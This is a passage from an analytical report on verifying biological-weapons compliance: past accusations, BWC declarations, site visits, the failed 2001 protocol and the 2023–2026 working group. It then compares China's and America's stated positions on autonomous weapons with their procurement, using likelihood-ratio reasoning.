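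Each side also made specific accusations that the evidence did not support. In 1952 China and North Korea, with Soviet support, accused the United States of spreading disease in the Korean War. An international commission led by the British biochemist Joseph Needham endorsed the charge, relying largely on evidence and witnesses that the Chinese authorities had provided. Handwritten copies of Soviet documents that emerged in 1998 describe the accusation as fictitious, and in one of them Moscow tells Mao Zedong that it had been misled. Because they are copies, they fall short of proof, and China still maintains the charge, but no good evidence for it has appeared.

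In 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins in Southeast Asia, where refugees had described a "yellow rain". The samples that refugees brought out were full of pollen. Meselson and other scientists showed that the samples matched the droppings of wild honeybees, which defecate in swarms, and British and American military laboratories could not reproduce the original finding of toxins. The US government has never withdrawn the charge. In January 1984 an American report repeated the toxin claim alongside the correct accusation that Moscow had an offensive programme, so readers could not safely judge the whole report by either claim.

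### Russia's charges about Ukraine

On 6 March 2022, ten days after invading Ukraine, Russia said it had found evidence of a military biological programme there, funded by the Pentagon. It published lists of strains, documents about American funding, and orders from Ukraine's health ministry telling laboratories to destroy dangerous microbes. It later added claims about research on migrating birds.

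Much of the factual background was true. Since 2005 the United States had spent about $200 million on 46 Ukrainian laboratories and health facilities. The money came through a programme that Congress created in the 1990s to secure the remains of the Soviet weapons complex, and Russian institutes had once received similar help. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which was responsible for the programme, had also run Project Bacchus, so a Russian observer had some reason to look closely at its spending.

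But the evidence Russia published would be about as likely to come from an innocent programme as from a guilty one. A public health laboratory keeps samples of the diseases that occur in its region. With an army approaching, it would be sensible to destroy them, and the World Health Organization said it had advised Ukraine to do so to prevent accidental releases. Several Russian biologists examined the published lists and saw nothing that pointed to weapons. On 8 March a senior American diplomat, Victoria Nuland, told the Senate that Ukraine had "biological research facilities" and that the United States was worried about Russian troops seizing them. Russian officials treated this as a confession, but a government hiding a weapons programme would be unlikely to reveal it in Senate testimony.

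Russia then used the Biological Weapons Convention's two procedures for complaints. Under Article V it called a formal consultative meeting of the treaty's members, held in Geneva in August and September 2022. The only previous meeting of this kind had been in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of releasing a crop pest. Russia put questions to the United States and Ukraine, and both replied. One question concerned an American patent for a drone that could release mosquitoes, but the patent did not show that anyone had built one. The meeting's final report recorded only that the members had reached no consensus.

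In October Russia became the first state to submit a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. Its draft resolution would have set up a commission of the Council's 15 members to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The resolution needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without the three vetoes.

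Neither procedure established whether the charge was true. The ten abstentions suggest that most members did not find the evidence convincing, but governments also had reasons to avoid taking sides in the war. The refusal to investigate is also weak evidence, because a guilty government would oppose an inquiry, but an innocent one might too if its accuser had a seat on it. The charge fails because Russia's evidence was about as likely to exist if the charge was false as if it was true (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The American accusation against Cuba in 2002 was no better supported.

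An independent inspection could have discredited the charge more effectively than a vote did. Without one, Russia could keep saying that the questions were unanswered.

### What Washington says about Russia

American law requires the State Department to report every year on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. The latest edition appears to be the one from April 2025, which covers 2024. It uses two levels of finding. A "violation" means the US government has determined that a country broke its obligations, while a "compliance concern" means it has reason to think so but is uncertain about the facts or the law.

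The US State Department assesses that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" in violation of Articles I and II of the Biological Weapons Convention. Article II requires members to destroy forbidden items or divert them to peaceful purposes. According to the department, Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and can now produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes.

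The department's published evidence is mostly about secrecy and buildings. Russia is renovating the 48th Central Scientific Research Institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, a military site where scientists once worked on turning viruses into weapons. Russia has also made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. In its annual declarations, it reports "nothing new to declare" about biodefence research, and the department says it has never revealed its military sites in them.

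These facts would prove little about a country with no history of such weapons. States also renovate laboratories for defensive work, and the American declarations of the 1990s left out whole agencies. Russia's case is different because the Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme and hid it for decades after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. That history justifies a high prior, and observers have little reason to lower it because outsiders have had no access to the key military sites for decades.

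The public evidence therefore supports the Article II finding better than the Article I finding. Russia has not shown that it got rid of what it inherited, and it is fair to expect a state that admitted to a programme to show this. The claim that Russia currently has a working programme needs more direct evidence, such as signs of recent production or an informant's account. The department may have such evidence, since it places some findings in secret annexes, but outsiders cannot assess it.

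Russia rejects the accusation. Its Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, dismissed the 2021 edition for its "lack of any conclusive evidence", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Her complaint about the public evidence is partly fair, but a government with an offensive programme would also deny having one, as the Soviet Union did for 17 years after the Convention took effect.

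### What Washington says about China

The findings on China are much weaker. The US State Department finds that China "previously engaged in activities with potential BW applications", including research on toxins for potential military purposes, and that this raises concerns about China's compliance with Article I. It does not accuse China of having an offensive programme today, and news reports often miss this distinction.

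The 2024 edition, as quoted by The Washington Times (2024), said that China had "continued to engage" in such activities, including "possible development of toxins for military purposes". The 2025 finding replaced "continued" with "previously" and "possible development" with "research". The second change matters legally, because Article I forbids development but does not mention research. However, the department may have edited the summary carelessly, since the analysis further down the 2025 text still refers to toxin and biotechnology "research and development" at Chinese military medical institutions in 2024.

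The department also assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. If so, China broke the treaty after joining in 1984. But the two production sites named in the report, in Beijing and Lingbao, were active before 1972, when China was not yet bound by the treaty. The department says it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated the old programme. China has never mentioned an offensive programme in its annual declarations.

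The current concern about China rests largely on marine toxins, which its military researchers identify and test but which it leaves out of its declarations. Such work can serve medicine as well as defence, and one painkiller in use today comes from the venom of a sea snail. The omission is worth asking about, but it is weak evidence of a weapons programme, as were the American omissions of the 1990s.

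The Nuclear Threat Initiative's country profile *China Biological Overview* notes that China has consistently maintained that it has no offensive programme. As with Russia, the denial is almost no evidence of whether such a programme exists.

Independent opinion is divided. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a group called the BioThreats Initiative had concluded from open Chinese sources that China's military is engaged in secret biological weapons work. But Mauroni and Cross (2025), in *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare*, found little reliable public information about any offensive programme, and pointed out that the US government has stopped short of claiming that there is one. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *China's State Support and Pricing Practices in the Biotechnology Sector* (2026), testimony to a US trade commission, judged that China's military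 is "likely not currently developing offensive biological weapons", although the basis for a programme had grown stronger. The rest of the testimony warned about Chinese biotechnology, and the think tank is usually very critical of Beijing. An offensive programme would have helped its argument, so its judgement that there probably isn't one carries some weight.

Mauroni and Cross are nonetheless worried, mainly because several Chinese officers wrote between 2005 and 2020 about the military promise of biotechnology, including attacks aimed at particular genes. They suggest that the absence of more recent discussion may mean the work is now classified. This counts both publication and silence as signs of danger, which makes sense only with separate evidence that the subject went secret. Chinese editors may instead have dropped a topic that became embarrassing after COVID-19.

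Their argument about capability is stronger. China could probably produce biological weapons at short notice if its leaders decided to, because its civilian biotechnology industry is large and closely tied to the military, but they may never make that decision. The State Department faces the same problem with Iran. It assesses that Iran has not abandoned its intention to work on biological weapons and could turn its legitimate research to that purpose, but concedes that it does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep that option open.

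### A biased record

The cases that outsiders have been able to settle are not typical. Investigators learned the truth about the Soviet Union from defectors and a president who wanted to break with the past, about Japan and Iraq after military defeat, and about South Africa after a change of government. A programme in a stable country with no defectors would still be unconfirmed. The settled cases also include the two largest programmes ever, the Soviet and the American, so they make biological weapons work look bigger and easier to spot than it usually is.

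Insiders and documents are often the decisive evidence, partly because they are good evidence and partly because cases without them stay open. This makes the record an imperfect guide to the value of different indicators. Nor does it show how often defectors' stories are false, since many false ones never attract enough attention to be checked. False accusations are also hard to disprove. It took an invasion and a search of the whole country to show that Iraq had no biological weapons, and no proper inspection ever tested the US suspicions about Cuba.

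The table sets out the main cases. The last two rows are open, so they should not count for or against the accuser.

| Case | What observers judged | What is now known | Decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Second World War | The Allies feared an advanced programme | Little offensive work | Wartime records and interrogations after defeat |
| Japan, Second World War | The Allies missed most of it | Large programme, used in China | Captured personnel and later testimony |
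| United States in Korea, 1952 | China and North Korea alleged germ attacks | Almost certainly false | Copies of Soviet documents, 1998 |
| United States after 1969 | Soviet officials believed in a hidden offensive programme | No sign of one, though the CIA kept small stocks until 1975 | Visits, records and the accounts of former officials |
| Soviet Union | Washington alleged a violation but underestimated its scale | Very large offensive programme | Defectors, autopsies, the map of victims and the 1992 admission |
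| "Yellow rain", 1981 | Washington alleged toxin attacks | Probably bee droppings | Pollen in the samples and failed repeat tests |
| South Africa under apartheid | Outsiders missed most of it | Small covert programme | Public hearings after the change of government |
| Iraq, to 1995 | UN inspectors suspected a hidden programme | Correct | Import records, then a senior defector and documents |
| Iraq, 2003 | Washington alleged an active programme | False | A search of the country after the invasion |
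| US-funded laboratories in Ukraine, 2022 | Russia alleged a weapons programme | No good evidence for it | None; the published documents fit public health work |
| Russia today | Washington alleges an offensive programme | Unresolved | Secrecy and an admitted past; no public proof of current production |
| China today | Washington has "concerns" but alleges no current programme | Unresolved | Toxin research and gaps in declarations, both weak |

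## What have declarations and visits achieved under the Biological Weapons Convention?

Part of Washington's case against Russia and China rests on gaps in the reports that members of the Biological Weapons Convention send one another every year. The members agreed to exchange these reports in 1986 because the treaty had no inspectors, and hoped to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The reports are confidence-building measures (CBMs), so they give nobody the power to establish a violation. Diplomats have since tried several times to add something stronger, usually some form of visit, but no attempt has led to a permanent system.

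### What states report

Experts drew up the first declaration forms in 1987, and the members expanded them in 1991. In 2011 the members dropped form D, which covered contacts between scientists, and they have not changed the forms since.

| Form | What a state reports | Since |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Research centres and laboratories, chiefly those with the highest containment | 1987 |
| A, part 2 | Its biodefence research programme | 1991 |
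| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | 1987 |
| C | Publication of research | 1987 |
| E | Laws and regulations | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
| G | Vaccine production plants | 1991 |

A cover sheet lets a state tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form.

Most of the information in these declarations describes a country's health system and laws. Only part 2 of form A and form F deal directly with military programmes. The most striking entry so far was in form F, where Russia acknowledged in 1992 that its offensive work had continued until that March, although Britain and the United States thought the account left out a great deal. Yeltsin had already admitted to the programme by then, so the form only recorded an admission that other evidence had prompted.

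The forms are also outdated, because part 1 of form A mainly covers high containment, which a weapons programme can do without.

Daniel Feakes, who heads the treaty's small support unit, told delegates in August 2025 that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", according to a United Nations transcript (2025). They are declarations in the sense that a state formally reports on its own facilities. Governments also use them to judge compliance, but his point was that nobody designed them for that purpose.

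### Who sends the reports and who reads them

For most of the system's history, fewer than half of the members reported in any given year. At least half did so in 2021, and in 2024 a record 113 states reported, about 60% of the membership. By 12 September 2025, the BWC Implementation Support Unit had received 108 reports for the next round and expected to pass the record. The number of states that have never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. Feakes attributed the rise in reporting to training and outreach, which voluntary donations largely pay for, and warned that it could reverse if the donations stopped.

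Every member can read every report, but outsiders, including independent researchers, can read only those that states choose to publish. In 2023, states published 31 of 104 reports. By August 2025, they had published 35% of the reports received that year.

In most member countries, few officials seem to read the reports that other members submit. At a workshop in Geneva in late 2024, the support unit polled about 60 of the officials who serve as their countries' contact points for the treaty. Only 7%, or about four people, regularly looked at other countries' reports, 34% sometimes did, and the rest hardly ever or never did. Intelligence analysts who don't attend these workshops may read the reports closely, so the poll probably understates how much the larger powers use them.

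### What 53 insiders think of the system

*BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest recent study of the reports. Between May 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held 37 interviews with 53 people (38 from national delegations and 15 independent experts) from 24 countries. They tagged the interviews with 73 topic labels and focused on topics that came up in at least ten interviews, or that delegates and independent experts raised at noticeably different rates.

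The interviewees disagreed about whether states have to report at all. In 1986 the convention's members called the measures "politically binding". Some delegates take that as an obligation and others as an invitation, and each reading had substantial support.

The other obstacle is the effort that reporting takes. A state has to find out which of its ministries, universities and companies do relevant work, and its first report takes far more time than later ones, which officials usually make by updating the previous year's. States that send a first report tend to continue. Of the 128 that had sent one by 2020, 88 went on to report in at least half of the following years. Japan has therefore proposed that newcomers begin with a single form.

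Interviewees worried more about what the reports leave out. Several said that states are unlikely to share anything incriminating, or anything that others could not learn elsewhere. Some errors are innocent, because governments differ over what counts as biodefence, but nobody has the job of distinguishing these from deliberate ones. The support unit counts reports but has no mandate to analyse them. One interviewee recalled an estimate that translating all the reports by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the Convention's annual budget. A new website offers machine translation, but only for public reports. The only agreed way to ask a state about an odd entry is through formal consultations under Article V, which many would take as an accusation.

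Delegates did say that compiling a report has a benefit largely unrelated to suspicion, because it forces a government to learn what its own laboratories are doing. Some governments had found gaps in their laws that way.

Shearer and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased. They invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, but about half of the invitations to delegations went unanswered, and 11 states declined. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with countries that report regularly. The study therefore gives a good account of the difficulties committed participants face but is a poor guide to why others do not take part. It opens by stating that the measures "have not made a meaningful impact" on confidence in compliance, although interviewees generally thought the reports helped, despite large obstacles. The study's harsher verdict is easier to defend,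 since an annual report did not decide any of the settled cases.

### What a missing declaration means

If a state leaves a military biology project out of its report, an observer's suspicion should depend on how often honest states do the same. In another illustrative case, 20% of 1,000 programmes are offensive and 80% of those go undeclared, so 160 of the 200 offensive programmes are missing from the reports.

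If one honest state in ten also omits such work, 80 of the 800 defensive programmes are missing too, and 160 of the 240 omissions, or 67%, come from offensive programmes. If half of the honest states omit it, 400 defensive programmes are missing, and the offensive share falls to 160 of 560, or about 29%, even though the suspected state has behaved the same way in both cases.

| Honest states that omit such work | Chance of an offensive programme after an omission | Chance after a declaration |
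|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 5% |
| 40% | 33% | 8% |
| 50% | 29% | 9% |

The middle row is based on the roughly 40% of members that sent no report in 2024. This is only a rough substitute for the figure an observer needs, the share of states with defensive military programmes that leave part of them out. Many of the absent states probably have no such programme, and a state can report every year and still omit things, as the United States did with its three secret projects. More reports would therefore not be enough. If every member reported but half held back their classified work, an omission would still mean only a 29% chance of an offensive programme.

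Each honest state that reports fully makes a dishonest state's omissions stand out more. A government that leaves a defensive project off its forms weakens its own later complaints about other states' omissions.

The calculation also assumes that cheats hide their programmes, but a cheat could declare the site and call the work defensive. If 80% of offensive programmes did that and honest states behaved as in the first row, a declaration would lower an observer's estimate only from 20% to about 18%. Russia told the August 2025 meeting that it had taken part every year since 1987, and the Soviet weapons programme was still running for the first few of those years. Someone therefore has to visit declared sites to check whether the work is defensive.

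### Britain, Russia and the United States

British and American experts first got inside Soviet institutes in January 1991, when they toured four sites belonging to Biopreparat, the network that Vladimir Pasechnik had described after defecting. Their hosts denied any weapons work and obstructed some of their questions. At VECTOR, the virology institute, a staff member let slip to the British microbiologist David Kelly that the institute was working with smallpox, which by international agreement only two laboratories, in Moscow and Atlanta, were supposed to hold. The visitors left rightly more suspicious than they had arrived, in large part because they knew from Pasechnik what to ask about.

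The three governments tried to make such visits regular in September 1992, after Yeltsin's admission. In a joint statement, Russia agreed to let the other two visit any non-military biological site at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings. Russian teams could then visit American and British sites on the same terms, and working groups would settle the rules for visits to military sites. Western teams went to Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams made return visits in early 1994.

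The return visits showed how a legitimate site can look suspicious. One stop was a Pfizer plant at Vigo, Indiana, which the US Army had built during the Second World War to make biological weapons. A visitor who already believed in a secret American programme could take the wartime buildings there as evidence of it.

The military visits never took place, and the talks about them petered out in the mid-1990s. The two sides wanted different things from the process. Britain and the United States wanted to confirm that the Soviet programme was over, so they cared most about Russia's military laboratories. Russia insisted on equal treatment, with access to comparable Western military sites, including some in other countries, and would not accept being inspected like a defeated power. Yeltsin probably also had limited control over the generals who had run the programme, and Western governments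 did not want to endanger other business with Moscow, such as securing its nuclear weapons.

The State Department still complains about the sites that the visits never reached. The process was most useful in 1991, before it had any rules, when it persuaded two governments that a defector was telling the truth. It was much less useful for showing that a programme had stopped, because that requires access to everything.

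### Expert study and practice inspections

During those visits, the wider membership asked whether anyone could verify compliance with the treaty at all. The 1991 review conference set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to consider the question from a scientific and technical standpoint. Led by the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, the group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures. These included remote measures, such as satellite images, surveys of scientific publications and data on trade in equipment, and measures that required access to sites, such as interviews, audits of records, sampling and continuous monitoring.

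VEREX concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some would be more useful in combination. Combining measures helps only when they supply separate information, as an audit of purchases and an interview with a technician would.

Several governments also held practice inspections. Britain ran them at government and commercial sites in the early 1990s, and Canada and the Netherlands held a joint one at a large vaccine plant. The organisers generally reported that inspectors could form a fair picture of a site without learning its secrets, provided that the hosts could cover some equipment or show only parts of a document. American companies were harder to persuade, because a production strain or growth recipe may be most of what a biotechnology company owns, and a single sample could reveal it.

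All of these trials took place at honest sites. They could measure how often inspectors raise false alarms and how much a host has to reveal, but not how often inspectors would catch a cheat. A likelihood ratio needs both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. The nearest thing to evidence on the detection rate comes from Iraq, where inspectors had powers that no sovereign state was going to accept in a treaty.

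### The protocol that failed in 2001

The Ad Hoc Group, also under Tóth, worked on a legally binding protocol from 1995 to 2001. In spring 2001 he proposed a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have made declarations compulsory and backed them with visits to declared sites, investigations of suspected breaches, and a permanent organisation to run the system. States still disagreed over definitions and trade. Iran and several other developing countries wanted the treaty's promise of peaceful cooperation to limit the export controls that richer states applied to biological equipment, but the exporters refused to give up those controls.

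On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. The United States argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a violator could leave its weapons work out of its declaration or clean up before a visit. It also argued that the protocol would expose the biodefence programmes and commercial secrets of honest states, and the United States had more of both than any other country. American officials also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls.

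European governments and many others accepted that the protocol would miss some violations, but they thought it would still make cheating riskier and more expensive and give governments a lawful, routine way to ask questions. Some of its supporters added that the draft was weak partly because American negotiators had spent years narrowing the provisions on visits. In December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

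Much of this argument was about two different numbers, the chance that a site is offensive if it passes a visit and the chance if it fails. Suppose that visits raise serious questions at 20% of offensive sites and 5% of honest ones. If 200 of 1,000 sites were offensive, visits would raise questions at 40 offensive sites and 40 honest ones. A site that passed would still have about a 17% chance of being offensive, down from 20%, so Washington was right that a clean visit would prove very little. A site that failed would have a 50% chance, which is a good reason to investigate further. Washington judged the system by whether it could show that a site was innocent, and by that standard it was bad. It might still have been worth having as a way to choose where to look next, if the follow-up investigations worked and the burden on honest laboratories was as low as the practice inspections suggested.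 Nobody has tested either condition on a large scale.

### Voluntary peer review

With a binding system out of reach, some states began inviting foreign experts to review their laboratories and regulations. France proposed the idea in 2011 and held a pilot exercise in Paris in December 2013. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg reviewed one another, and Morocco later hosted a review. In 2016 Germany, whose military biologists had faced the Sunshine Project's accusation fifteen years earlier, opened its armed forces' microbiology institute in Munich to foreign experts.

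The most contested case was the Lugar Center in Tbilisi, a Georgian public health laboratory built with American money. Russia had accused it of weapons work, as it later accused the laboratories in Ukraine. In November 2018 Georgia let international experts tour the building. They reported no signs of weapons work. Russia did not take part in the visit and continued its accusations.

Such visits can be useful despite that outcome. Russia was unlikely to change its mind, but other governments could weigh the experts' account against Russia's. The more serious weakness is that the host decides what the visitors see, as on the Cuban tours of 2002. Visits would be more useful if the visitors could choose, on the day, which building in the state's annual report to see. Shearer and colleagues suggest combining site visits with the reports, which would at least give visitors something to check.

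### The working group of 2023 to 2026

The 2022 review conference broke what its president, the Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, called a 21-year deadlock. It set up a working group with 60 days of meetings over four years to propose ways to strengthen the treaty, including verification. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

Most of the argument about the annual reports concerned seemingly minor improvements. The draft that delegates discussed in August 2025 included training for officials, a network of states willing to help others, a regular review of the forms, and a requirement that the support unit compile facts from the reports. Switzerland wanted the compilation to go beyond counting. Iran asked that it exclude open sources and thought the new procedure for updating the forms was unnecessary. Iran and Russia stressed that the reports could not replace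 a legally binding verification system.

Russia also wants a new form for reporting military biological activities that states carry out in other countries. The proposal is plainly aimed at American-funded laboratories such as those in Ukraine. Several people interviewed by Shearer and colleagues called it politically motivated, and one was interested in the information but could not take the proposal seriously because it came from Russia. The request is still fair, because governments do fund such work abroad, the present forms cover it poorly, and a record made before 2022 would have helped answer Russia's charges. The same standard applies to Russia, though, which according to the State Department has never revealed its own military sites in its reports. Some delegates also fear that such a form would cast suspicion on ordinary health cooperation and that this would mainly harm poorer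 countries.

All delegations accept that the 2027 review conference should create a further working group on verification, but they disagree about what it may discuss. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), from the newsletter CBW Events, records that in February 2026 the United States proposed restricting the group to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many others objected. Some want verification to cover the promise of peaceful cooperation in Article X, and some pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions. The American list covers the core of the problem for an observer trying to learn whether a programme is offensive, but it leaves out Article III, which forbids helping anyone else to acquire the weapons.

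The other dispute is about the phrase "legally binding". Some delegations say that no effective verification system has ever been voluntary, while others want to allow a mix of binding and non-binding measures. The United States raised questions about the phrase again in August.

The negotiators have nonetheless made considerable progress on the draft text. About half of it had provisional agreement when the December 2025 session closed, according to CBW Events (2025), and the chair's count reached about 75% in February 2026. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that the count was 93.5% by the end of the August session, including text that delegates had accepted only informally. The section on the annual reports was among the last that delegates agreed that month. Its final paragraph balances proposals for new forms against proposals for voluntary measures.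 Iran and the United States had both asked for more time to consider it, and the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, remarked that "we can have agreement between USA and Iran".

These percentages overstate the progress made, because every agreed paragraph lapses if the whole text fails. The questions still open in August were among the hardest, including sanctions on trade, how far the new bodies must work by consensus, and what the members' annual meeting may decide. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) shows that the annual meeting in December 2025 could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and adopted its report on the first day of a session planned for three.

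The group had not adopted its text when its final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with four more days to run. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told delegates in a video message that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance. If the group adopts the text, it goes to the review conference in 2027, which could set up advisory bodies on science and on cooperation, as well as the new group on verification, but none of these would have the right to enter a laboratory.

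Bencini has warned that if the session fails, "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to talk privately about moving the work to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. That might help with investigating an attack, but it would do little to help an observer judge what a laboratory is for, because the protocol does not forbid making the weapons.

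## Where do stated positions on autonomous targeting and laboratory work diverge?

On 13 April 2018, China's delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons called for a new treaty "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". Like the Geneva Protocol, the ban would have covered using the weapons but not making them. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous swarms of drones that coordinate with one another. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared the two announcements and concluded that China's diplomacy was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons.

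Kania was probably right, but the announcements did not contradict each other, because a proposal to ban use does not restrict development. To find a real divergence, an observer has to establish what a state has promised, what its laboratories and buyers are doing, and whether that work would break the promise if it succeeded. China, the United States and Russia show fewer contradictions than one might expect, mainly because they have promised so little. None has clearly committed in published policy to a human approval step.

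### China's five conditions

A few days before it called for a ban, China submitted a position paper that described lethal autonomous weapons by five characteristics. In a July 2022 working paper, China kept all five with small changes of wording (People's Republic of China, 2022). It called weapons that have them "unacceptable" and suggested banning them by treaty, as states had earlier banned blinding lasers.

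| Condition | China's description | A weapon escapes if |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive or other means to kill | It is unarmed |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | A person takes part at any stage |
| No termination | Once started, nobody can stop it | It has a working off switch |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | It can tell some targets from others |
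| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and exceeds human expectations | Its software stays fixed after training |

A weapon is forbidden only if it meets all five conditions at once. Few armies would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills at random, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Because the fourth condition is that the weapon kills indiscriminately, a laboratory that improves target recognition is moving the weapon out of the forbidden class.

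China's paper also describes "acceptable" weapons, which may be highly autonomous but are "always under human control". This means, among other things, that people can suspend the weapon at any time and that it complies with the law of war. A drone that found, selected and attacked a vehicle without anyone's approval could meet that description if an operator had a reliable stop button. Some weapons fit neither class. A missile that attacks tanks and ignores lorries, but that nobody can recall, is not "unacceptable", because it discriminates, or "acceptable", because nobody can suspend it.

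China's paper says little about laboratories. It asks states to "enhance self-restraint on research and development activities" but lets each choose its own measures. It also holds that autonomy in reconnaissance drones raises no humanitarian concern, because they are outside the "killing chain", the sequence of steps that ends in an attack. Yet the paper lists observation as a step in that chain. The exemption is generous, because an armed drone can use the same recognition software as a reconnaissance drone.

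China's position has hardly changed since. According to Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), China kept the five conditions throughout the 2025 talks. In October 2025 it told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it would support a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states had agreed on definitions and scope. The next month it abstained on a resolution urging states to complete the elements of a possible treaty. 156 states voted for it, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Mako thinks China's idea of control is closer to supervising a weapon than to approving each attack, and the 2022 wording supports his view.

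China's armed forces have used a much broader definition. A 2011 military dictionary, which Kania quotes, defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The definition does not depend on whether anyone can stop the weapon or whether it learns. The air force's swarms could therefore meet the military's definition but, if someone could call them back, fall outside the diplomats' definition.

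Kania nonetheless doubted that the Chinese military would use fully autonomous weapons in battle. Its command culture is highly centralised, and it hesitates to trust even junior officers with independent decisions. That gives it a practical reason to keep control of such weapons, whatever its diplomats say.

### What China's armed forces have asked to buy

Much of the open-source evidence on Chinese military AI comes from tenders, in which a buyer describes a system and invites offers to supply it. In *China’s Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined thousands of tenders that the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. They looked at AI for command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. The sample contained more than 9,000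 unclassified tenders, according to *Learning about China’s Military AI Wish List*, a review of the study by the security company Rescana.

The researchers found that the Chinese military wanted AI in every domain of warfare. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists drone swarms, unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking, autonomous decision-making systems, and target acquisition on land, at sea and in space. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* reports that the buyers also favoured prototypes and quick purchases.

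Tenders are better evidence than speeches because the buyer expected to pay for the result. But a tender shows only what the buyer wanted. It may attract no serious offer, or the product may fail its tests. Public tenders also leave out secret projects, which are the most likely place for work that contradicts a country's diplomatic position. The sample ends in December 2024, and because it contains no American or Russian tenders, the total cannot show whether China's interest is unusual.

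An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), covered nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. A contract is stronger evidence than a tender, because the buyer has chosen a supplier. The difference between the two studies' totals is not good evidence that Chinese demand has grown sharply, because the studies counted different kinds of document over periods of different length.

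The tender study was also written for US policymakers. CSET drew lessons from it about reforming US defence purchasing and keeping export controls on advanced chips. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* used the same documents in April 2026, while a congressional committee was preparing to discuss export restrictions. This policy purpose does not make the tenders less genuine, but it may affect which ones readers hear about.

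Published research is more cautious than the tenders. CSET has also reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare, and found that Chinese defence experts expected technical problems to limit what their armed forces could do with it. Those worries are consistent with a military that wants to keep people in charge for practical reasons, or with one that plans to remove them as soon as the technology works.

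Very little of this evidence conflicts with China's stated position. China has never renounced target recognition or swarms, so tenders for them are about equally likely whether or not it is sincere in the 2022 paper (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The requests for autonomous decision-making deserve more attention, because software that decided on attacks without a commander could break the promise of constant human control. But the same label could cover a program that chooses supply routes, and an observer would need the full text of each tender to know which was meant.

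### American doctrine and the phrase at its centre

The main American policy on autonomous weapons dates from November 2012. Its current public text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive distinguishes three levels of autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon can do the same, but a person can step in and stop it.

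The directive regulates all three and bans none. When the Pentagon revised it in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official then responsible for the policy, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a commander can exercise human judgement in this sense by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without having to control it manually.

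Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an official as saying in June 2026 that under the directive a human is "always in the loop". The phrase normally means that a person approves each attack, which the directive does not require. An observer who relied on the official's claim would see a broken promise if the United States fielded an operator-supervised weapon, even though the directive allows such weapons. Public accounts of Nixon's 1969 decision on biological weapons can mislead observers in the same way.

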